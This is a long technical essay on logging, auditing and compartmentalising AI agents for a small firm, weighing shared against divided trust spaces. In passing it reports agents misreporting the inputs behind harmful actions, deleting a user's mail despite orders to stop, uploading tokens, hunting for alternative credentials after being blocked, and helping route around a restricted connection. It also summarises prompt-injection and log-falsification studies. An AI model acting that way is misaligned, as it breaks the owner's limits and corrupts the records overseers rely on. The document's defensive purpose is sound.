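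The entry would look the same if the support agent had made the payment at a stranger's request. It identifies the firm and shows that the key was valid, but it doesn't show who asked for the payment or whether the owner's table of permissions allowed it.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. When an agent acts for one person, he wants both the agent's name and the person's name in the log.

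Harmful actions under a trusted account can also escape notice. Eykholt and colleagues report that existing monitoring did not flag malicious activity by the agents they tested, because the activity came from trusted internal services instead of outside addresses. The products also didn't always log what the agents did internally.

### From 52 inputs to six

At 14:02, three sessions were open on the firm's runtime, one for each agent. Together they had received 40 messages and 12 web pages, so any of these 52 inputs could have led to the payment.

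The runtime's transcripts would normally show which session called the payment tool. In a single trust space, that doesn't clear the other two. Another session could have sent the request to the one that paid, or left text in a file that it read. An agent with a shell could also have read the key from disk and paid without calling the tool, or changed a transcript afterwards. If *I(s)* is the set of inputs that session *s* took in before the payment, then

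candidates = the union of *I(s)* over every session *s* that could have made or influenced the payment.

Now suppose each channel has its own compartment and its own credential. The bank's log shows the credential of the owner's compartment, and no text from the other two compartments could have reached that one. The auditor has only one session left to check, and can read its six inputs in a few minutes. Four are messages the owner wrote, and two are supplier emails the owner pasted in.

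Neither separate credentials nor separate files would be enough alone. If the agents had separate credentials but shared files, the auditor would know which agent paid, but any of the 52 inputs could have prompted the payment. If they had separate files but shared one key, the bank's log would not show which of the three agents paid, and the auditor would have to rely on the runtime's own transcripts to identify it.

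Stored memory can enlarge either set. If the owner's session began by loading notes that the agent had written from 300 earlier inputs, there would be 306 candidates with compartments and 352 without. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) point out in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* that an attacker sometimes changes a stored document directly instead of sending hostile text through the application, so the application can log only the harm that follows.

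The set shrinks again if the runtime records which input each note came from. If only one of the loaded notes mentions the payee's account, the auditor can trace that note to its source email. The same records help with recovery. As Thakker warns, an instruction the agent wrote into its memory can survive the end of the session and the revocation of the credentials, so the firm has to clean everything the agent could write to.

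### What each entry should record

A useful runtime log would have an entry like this for the payment:

| Field | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | `req-7f31` | Links this entry to others |
| Verified sender | The owner's permanent user ID | Principal |
| Channel | The owner's private chat | Principal and permission |
| Session | `owner-0212` | Agent and input |
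| Input digests | Six codes, one for each input | Input |
| Tool and arguments | Payment tool, 380 euros, account ending 4417 | Permission |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the rule that applied | Permission |
| Credential identifier | `pay-owner-88` | Agent |
| Delegation chain | The owner, then the owner's agent | Agent and principal |

A digest is a short code that a hash function produces from a text. Changing a single character gives a different code, so anyone with a copy of the text can check whether it is the one the model received. The digest doesn't reveal what the text was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need the complete inputs to the model to reconstruct an incident, so the firm also has to store the text.

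The runtime should also record refusals, since a series of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime designed to log a permission decision for every attempted tool call, and a start and an end for every call it carries out. A fixed identifier for each call links these events, even when model providers represent calls differently.

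### Joining the firm's log to the bank's

The request identifier should appear in both logs. The runtime can create it when the owner's message arrives, and the credential broker can send it to the bank with the payment, for example in the reference field. Software engineers call this a trace identifier because it lets them follow one request through several services. Eykholt and colleagues list OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for such records, among the efforts under way in 2025 to improve logging for agents.

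If a service has no field for the identifier but does log tokens, the broker can use a new short-lived token for each request and record which one it used. Otherwise the auditor has to match entries by time, amount and payee, which may not work if two payments are similar or the clocks are out of sync.

The auditor should compare the logs in both directions. A payment in the bank's log without a matching entry in the firm's suggests that someone used the credential without going through the broker. A payment in the firm's log without a match at the bank may have failed, or someone may have invented the entry.

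### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who can edit the log can also blame the wrong agent. A hash chain makes such edits visible. In the design described by *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry has a number, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash:

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, *entryₙ*)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If someone changes the channel in entry 5 from "support inbox" to "owner's private chat", the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person replaces that hash too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 6, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle leaves a gap in the numbers.

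A person who controls the whole log can change entries and recalculate every hash. To detect this, the firm has to regularly send the latest hash to a place where that person can't change it. If the firm stores a hash there at noon and someone rewrites the morning's entries at three, the new chain will not contain the noon hash. Entries added after noon don't have this protection until the firm stores the next hash.

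Tamper-evident logging long predates AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates, applies a related method across the internet. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that if an organisation runs the log within its own trust domain, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

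### Why someone else has to write the record

A hash chain protects log entries once they are written, but it can't show that the entries are true or that none are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its design goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why stronger signatures or hashes can't show that a runtime's log is complete. If the runtime leaves out a forbidden payment, the signatures and hashes on its other entries are still valid, so an auditor with only those entries can't distinguish it from a runtime that never made the payment. One authenticated forbidden action and a complete list of permissions are enough to disprove a claim that an agent kept to its permissions, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any violation.

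In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness in coding agents, the part of the runtime that passes messages between the model and the tools and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

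The researchers then used a second log, kept by software outside the harness, that recorded all traffic to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Checking each log against the other revealed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

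It also found gaps that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, for this or one other reason, and nothing in the records indicated the gaps.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code. A second model also found none and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The human reviewers did not check this question.

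The second log works only if the harness can't write to it or contact the model by another route. An operator who controls both logs could falsify both, but the model's provider keeps a separate copy. For all 708 model calls in the runs with GPT-5.5, the provider's copies matched the second log exactly.

For the small firm, the credential broker can be the second writer. It already records its decisions outside the agent, and it can also record the credential and the arguments. The channel adapter can record the sender before the model reads anything. The bank keeps a third log, which nobody at the firm can change.

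The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than any of these. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that it had removed a password that was still in the mailbox. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents in a simulated bank to list the inputs behind each action. In one set of 54 runs with hostile text, four attacks succeeded. In all four, the agent's list for its first harmful action omitted the input with the hostile text, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. Four cases on a single task can't establish a rate, but they show that an agent can omit the hostile input from its list when an attack succeeds.

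### How well people and models reconstruct events

Even an honest log is useful only if someone can interpret it correctly. Researchers have tested several parts of that work.

| Task | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the fault a coding agent was working on | Dai and colleagues | Three models succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs |
| Notice a careful change to a record | Dai and colleagues | People flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones |
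| Find the source that an agent cited | Yun and colleagues | One model gave unsupported answers in 26 of 28 cases when a lookup table was missing |
| Find where hostile text entered an application | Cai and colleagues | A specialised tool succeeded in all eight incidents |

In the study by Dai and colleagues, the models identified the fault well but judged their evidence poorly. They overestimated the share of their citations that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. One model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

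In the study by Yun and colleagues, agents cited inputs by short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table linked each label to a stored record. A firm could easily lose such a table. Yun and colleagues gave two models saved logs and asked which record the agent had cited. Without the table, the evidence could not support any answer in 28 of the 64 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of those cases. It guessed correctly in 22, so an evaluation that checked only the answers would have rated it highly.

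With the table, the same model gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple matching program made no mistakes with or without the table, because it declined to answer when the evidence was missing. An auditor should therefore use ordinary software to look up which record a label refers to. The firm has to keep the table, the tool calls with their results and order, and the original request with the channel it came through.

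Cai and colleagues worked on a different gap, where an application's log may record that the agent searched its knowledge base but not which line of code brought in the hostile text. In GPT-Researcher, an open-source research assistant, they found 1,895 function calls that could have introduced it, and clues in the log narrowed these only to 1,518. Their tool, Origin, groups the calls by the kind of source they read from, so an investigator can search only those that read the knowledge base, for example. It identified the right call in all eight incidents they studied, across five applications.

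Origin covers applications whose code sets the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents like OpenClaw, where the model chooses each step as it goes, so their results don't show how easily an investigator could trace an incident in the small firm's assistant.

### Which of the six inputs caused the payment?

Even if the firm's record is complete and accurate, it doesn't show which input caused the payment, because the model processed all six together. It does show that the six inputs were in the model's context at 14:02 and that both pasted emails mentioned bank details.

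Asking another model to read the log and decide which step caused a payment is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best method on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for identifying the step that caused an agent's failure. Newer models may do better, but a transcript shows only what came before the payment, and many earlier events have no effect on it.

A better test is to run the session again without one of the inputs. The effect of input *i* is

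effect(*i*) = *P*(payment | all six inputs) − *P*(payment | all inputs except *i*),

where "payment" means a payment to the same unfamiliar account. Imagine that the auditor runs each version 20 times. With all six inputs, the agent makes the payment 18 times. Without the second supplier email, it does so once. Without any one of the others, it does so between 16 and 19 times. The second email then has an estimated effect of 0.85, and the others have little or none.

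Removing one input at a time to see whether the agent's action changes can give misleading results when several inputs contribute to the action. If two emails contain the same false account number, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both appear harmless. If the agent pays only after reading both emails, removing either one prevents the payment, so each appears fully responsible.

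One solution is to test combinations of inputs and average the difference each input makes, which is called its Shapley value. Shah tried this on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the third scored near zero. The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Six inputs have 64 combinations, which would take 1,280 runs at 20 runs each. The shared runtime's 52 inputs have about 4.5 quadrillion. An auditor can test a random sample of these, but isolation leaves far fewer combinations to test.

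### Why a replay may not match the original

Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero, which should remove deliberate randomness, because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. Some newer models may not accept that setting. Shah's system therefore compares many runs instead of one and reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

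Randomness also complicates tests of individual steps. Rerunning the session from an early step randomly changes every later decision too, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

By the time of the audit, the bank balance is lower, the order list may have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The auditor can't use the real payment tool in a replay, because that might trigger a second payment. Shah leaves real tools with lasting effects out of scope and uses simulated ones, but a simulated bank that behaves differently from the real one could change the result.

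Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how faithfully a saved state can reproduce a run. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored it and let a fixed script continue, with no language model involved. When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and this rose to 20 cases when the failure rate was 20%.

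The saved copies had the same hash as the original state, but they left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the error. When the researchers also saved the position, every run matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, and the study doesn't show how much such differences would change a model's behaviour.

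Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by rerunning the agent with that history changed. They also want the tester to report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run, and they found no earlier method that did so. *CausalFlow* (2026), for instance, replaces one step with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and labels the step responsible if any correction leads to success. This is useful for finding a repair, but the agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

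Yun and colleagues tried replaying runs with the suspected input removed, but found only one case suitable for the test. The harmful action did not recur in two runs with the input or in two without it, so they could not draw a conclusion about the input's effect. An auditor investigating a single payment could easily get a similarly inconclusive result.

### An influential input may be harmless

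Identifying the input that caused the payment doesn't show that the payment was wrong, because authorised actions often depend on outside text too. For example, the owner might ask the assistant to put a supplier's opening hours in the calendar.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) examines a score that some security tools use to detect prompt injection. The score compares how much the user's request and outside text each contribute to an action, by removing each in turn. In 24 test cases, the researchers moved one necessary value from the user's request to the result of a legitimate tool, leaving the action and the user's permission unchanged. The score shifted towards the range that suggests an attack in every case. On average, it shifted further than when the researchers changed the action to one the user had not authorised.

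The auditor therefore has to determine separately whether the payment was permitted and what caused it. The policy decision in the firm's log shows whether a rule allowed the payment, and a replay can suggest which email prompted it. If the owner's rule allowed payments to any account mentioned in the chat, the second email may have caused a permitted payment, and the firm has to change the rule.

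### The privacy cost of keeping the text

The records that help an auditor most are also the most sensitive. The support inbox contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and the owner's chat may contain salaries or passwords. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that full logs can contain personal information, and suggests that companies include shortened versions in incident reports and be prepared to give investigators more complete logs if needed.

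Omitting certain types of content from logs may not remove enough. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how KimiClaw, a service based on OpenClaw, omits some large encoded data from its log files. The logs may still contain fragments of content and details about each message.

A firm could store only digests of messages to protect privacy, but someone who suspects that a message was "yes", or that it contained one of a few hundred account numbers, can compute the digest of each possibility and look for a match. If the firm computes the digests with a secret key, only someone with the key can do this.

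Encryption lets a firm keep the text but limit who can read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and lets the operator reveal one event without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* describes a hash chain that covers only the decisions and the digests of the content, so the system can erase the encrypted text when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. Afterwards, an auditor can still confirm that the agent requested a payment at 14:02 and that a rule allowed it.

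But deleting content can make the question about inputs impossible to answer. If the firm deletes content after six months, and a false account number stayed in the agent's memory for eight before anyone used it, the original email may be gone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could do more harm. The firm would therefore keep the text behind payments and stored notes longer than ordinary support messages. The agents must also have no access to the logs, or an attacker who misleads one agent could read everyone's correspondence.

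### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers that supply systems in the EU, wherever those providers are based.

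| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period.

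Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a hash chain or a second writer, and a log could meet its general wording without showing which input led to an action. According to *AUDITA* (2026), an IETF draft proposes a format for agent logs with hash chains and optional signatures, and maps it to Article 12.

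These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The EU signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also clarifies the scope of the Act's grace period for some systems already in use.

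An assistant that answers customers and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so these articles would not apply to the small firm. If the firm also used the assistant to rank job applicants, it would probably have to keep the assistant's logs, starting in December 2027.

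## When is one shared trust space good enough, and what does dividing it cost?

Compartments, provenance labels, narrow credentials and independent logs all take work, and many people run an assistant without any of them. OpenClaw deliberately puts one owner's channels, tools and credentials in a single trust space, for reasons good enough that any argument for dividing that space should address them.

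### The case for sharing

A personal assistant is useful because it brings together information its owner would otherwise have to combine by hand. To reschedule a call with a supplier, it may need the supplier's email, the owner's calendar and a note from last week's chat. OpenClaw's stated reason for putting all direct messages in one session by default is continuity across devices and channels.

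The owner also already has every permission the assistant uses. An owner who can read the firm's files and pay its invoices gains no power by asking the assistant to do these things, so a permission check between the owner's chat and calendar would protect nobody.

According to OpenClaw's *Multiple gateways*, most setups need only one gateway, and a second is for stronger isolation or redundancy, such as a spare bot that can repair the main one. Someone who uses an assistant alone therefore doesn't have to run a second gateway for protection against other users.

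This position doesn't assume that the model is safe. OpenClaw sets out an order of defence with three steps:

1. **Identity first.** Decide who can message the agent.
2. **Scope next.** Decide where the agent can act, through group allowlists, tool lists, sandboxes and device permissions.
3. **Model last.** Assume that someone can manipulate the model, and limit the damage this could do.

Ordinary software checks the sender's identity before the model processes a message, so a stranger whose message fails the check can't use it to influence the model. OpenClaw also advises owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

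### One owner, several levels of trust

The main argument against a single shared trust space is that even an assistant with one owner reads text written by strangers. Suppose the owner asks about a supplier's web page. The identity check passes because the owner sent the request, and the scope check passes because the owner may use every tool. Whether the assistant follows an instruction on the page then depends only on the model, which OpenClaw ranks last among these defenses.

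To address this problem, OpenClaw recommends a separate reader agent, with no tools or read-only access, that summarises outside text for the main agent. This works best if software limits the reader to a fixed set of answers, as FIDES can.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises two tests which suggest that OpenClaw's default settings give an owner little protection. In the first, the defaults stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. In the second, attacks on a live installation succeeded 24.6% of the time, and between 64% and 74% of the time after researchers had poisoned the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge.

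Newer models strengthen the argument for sharing one trust space. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", where a separate classifier checks the agent's actions. Even with no permission checks, the average success rate against these models was 0.09%. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

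These rates are much lower than those of earlier models. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results don't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the newer ones. Because the rates also differed between the two companies' models, an owner who switches models may change the assistant's security without changing any permissions.

The argument from the owner's rights has another weakness, even when there is no attacker. An owner may have the right to empty an inbox but not want the assistant to do it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases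 from the company's internal incident log, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a production database. In a shared trust space, mistakes like these can affect everything the owner has access to.

### What division costs

The most immediate loss is context. If the small firm separates the support inbox from the owner's chat, the owner can't find out in the chat whether a customer has replied unless the firm builds a way to pass that information between them. The support agent also won't have access to the owner's promise of a discount to the customer.

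Dividing the trust space also adds set-up and maintenance work. With three compartments, the firm has to install ten tools instead of six, each ideally with its own credential. If it uses OpenClaw's Fleet tool, it has to configure model and chat accounts inside each cell. According to OpenClaw's *Fleet*, the operator upgrades and backs up each cell separately, and has to stop a cell to back it up. The backups contain login secrets, so the firm would have three sensitive archives to protect.

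Maintenance scripts need changes too. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a status command that used to check one port and one log file. After the split, it had to find every gateway and report on each.

The computing overhead is modest by comparison. By default, Fleet limits each cell to 2 GB of memory and two processors, so three cells could use at most 6 GB and six processors. Isolation can also slow the agent down, though IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries.

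Failed tasks are likely to be a bigger drawback of dividing a trust space than extra hardware, since agents under CaMeL and FIDES failed many tasks that they completed without policy checks. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Anthropic was promoting an alternative when it wrote this, but the description fits the firm, where somebody has to decide which compartments get each tool the owner adds.

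### Who writes the rules?

An ordinary program does a fixed job, so its developer can list the files and services it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this is harder with a language model, which can do many different jobs depending on the request. The paper suggests that software could infer a policy from the user's prompt, administrators could write one, or a model could help by asking the user about gaps in the request.

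Several research systems try to automate the work. According to Yan, Progent generates rules about tools and their arguments, and MiniScope reconstructs a service's permission hierarchy from its OAuth configuration. Both work mainly in terms that developers understand, while the owner of a small firm is more likely to think about spending money or deleting files.

Yan tested whether people could write rules in those everyday terms. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

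One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the actions that a model had not already allowed. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked |
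|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions when the action came up, and they usually approved it. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

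Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group differed significantly only from the group that approved every action. Even so, the experiment shows that letting users write rules doesn't guarantee better protection, though it doesn't prove that writing rules makes people careless.

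"Ask" was often a sensible choice. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested as well as the lounge pass. Only a rule tied to the task could have allowed the ride and blocked the pass, and someone would have to write one for each task. Neither of the actions involving private information was necessary, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing the user needed. But 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for private information, and they approved about 70% of those actions when prompted.

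Models make mistakes with rules too. Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. Yan still concludes that the sorting is too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

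A model can also learn from a user's earlier choices to predict which permissions they would grant. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy on high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% when the model had no record of the user's past decisions. But accuracy here means agreement with the user, and the same study found that people still tend to grant too much, so an accurate model can grant too much as well.

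The small firm's owner can fill in its table of 24 channel-tool pairs by hand. A company with 20 channels and 50 tools would have 1,000 pairs, so it would need to deny access by default and make someone responsible for each exception.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Instead of writing rules in advance, an owner can have the runtime ask for approval before each important action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between being interrupted many times by these requests and relying on review by a model they can neither inspect nor control.

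Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts; earlier in the year it reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command.

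Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment and may have cared less about it than about their own computers. These problems do not explain the drop during long sessions as easily, because that comparison is between prompts in the same study.

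Participants in Yan's experiment did much better when they approved every action, blocking 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but both results fit the idea that people read prompts better when they are few and easy to understand.

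Developers' own accounts of how they review permission requests are more favorable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee objected to having to click something "every 10 seconds".

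Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper collected reports of problems, so it can't show how often approval goes wrong.

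Automatic review also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

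This is a reason for the small firm to divide the runtime before adding approval prompts. If the owner had to approve all 40 customer replies each day, a fraudulent invoice would appear among dozens of requests the owner was used to accepting. If the support agent can't pay anyone, and software handles invoices that match an order, the owner sees only the few payments that need a decision.

### A route around a restricted connection

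Restrictions can also lead people to look for workarounds. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee who wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation system. The company's MCP connection appeared to block this, so the employee asked about using an API token instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

NordLayer, a security vendor, says it found the incident with its monitoring product, AI Scout. TechRadar doesn't name the company involved or the assistant, and presents no independent confirmation. It notes that the employee may only have wanted convenience.

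The story is plausible because the restriction applied to only one connection, and another credential could still reach the same pages. To prevent this, the company would have had to limit what tokens could read in Confluence itself or who could create them. TechRadar also recommends that companies provide approved routes to the information people need, which would remove the reason for the workaround.

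Agents sometimes search for credentials in other places without being asked. In NordLayer's other case, an engineer's project instructions directed a coding assistant to a file that contained a GitLab token and production passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which held more passwords. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

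Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems should let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. That would tell the agent what the user wants, but the operator would still need to remove the spare credential. When dividing a runtime, the operator therefore has to check for other ways to reach each service, including any token that an employee can create.

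### Four deployments compared

How much separation an agent needs depends mainly on whose text it reads, who can message it and how much harm its tools could do.

| Deployment | Least separation the evidence justifies | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, no outside content | None between channels, but a sender check based on permanent identifiers | The assistant starts reading text or installing skills from other people |
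| One owner with web and mail | A reader without important tools for outside text, and checks outside the model on payments, shell commands and outgoing data | The assistant can't send data out or do anything costly or hard to reverse |
| A mutually trusting team | One gateway for the team, with its own machine or container and no personal accounts | One member may not see or do something that another may |
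| An agent open to the public | A separate gateway whose credentials allow little more than answering the sender | The agent stores private data about individual customers |

A shared trust space is a reasonable choice when an agent has **one owner and no outside content**. Nobody else can put text in front of the model, so dividing the channels would add work without stopping an attacker. The agent can still make mistakes, but keeping backups and leaving out tools the owner doesn't need protect against those better than division would. Few assistants stay in this category for long, because a single web search or attachment brings in outside content.

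**One owner with web and mail** is the hardest case, because sharing is most useful here and the owner has no other users to worry about. Attacks on the newest models have low success rates, which may justify sharing for an assistant that can only read and prepare drafts for the owner to send, provided it has no other way to send data out. Those rates don't justify sharing for an assistant that can make payments, because one successful attack in a thousand could be expensive. Zheng and colleagues point out that a growing number of OpenClaw's users have no technical background. For users who can't manage compartments, the simplest measure is to remove the payment and shell tools from the assistant that reads email.

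For **a mutually trusting team**, OpenClaw considers a shared agent acceptable if it is used only for business. It recommends running the agent on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with separate browser profiles and accounts, and warns against signing in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. Every member must also be allowed to do everything the agent can do, so a single payroll folder that some members may not open can rule out sharing. If the team's agent also reads web pages or outside email, it needs the same checks as the owner's agent.

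A firm that runs **an agent open to the public** should assume that any stranger can use all of the agent's authority. OpenClaw describes open access to direct messages and groups as a last resort. A separate gateway keeps strangers away from the firm's other credentials, but it doesn't protect customers from one another. If the agent remembers their orders or complaints, each customer needs a separate compartment. If the agent has no tools and knows only what is on the firm's website, all customers can share one trust space, as long as the firm caps its spending on their model calls.

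The small firm combines the last three deployments: a team chat, a public inbox, and an owner who uses web and mail. Three compartments are therefore close to the minimum it can justify, and the owner's compartment still needs its own checks on text from strangers.
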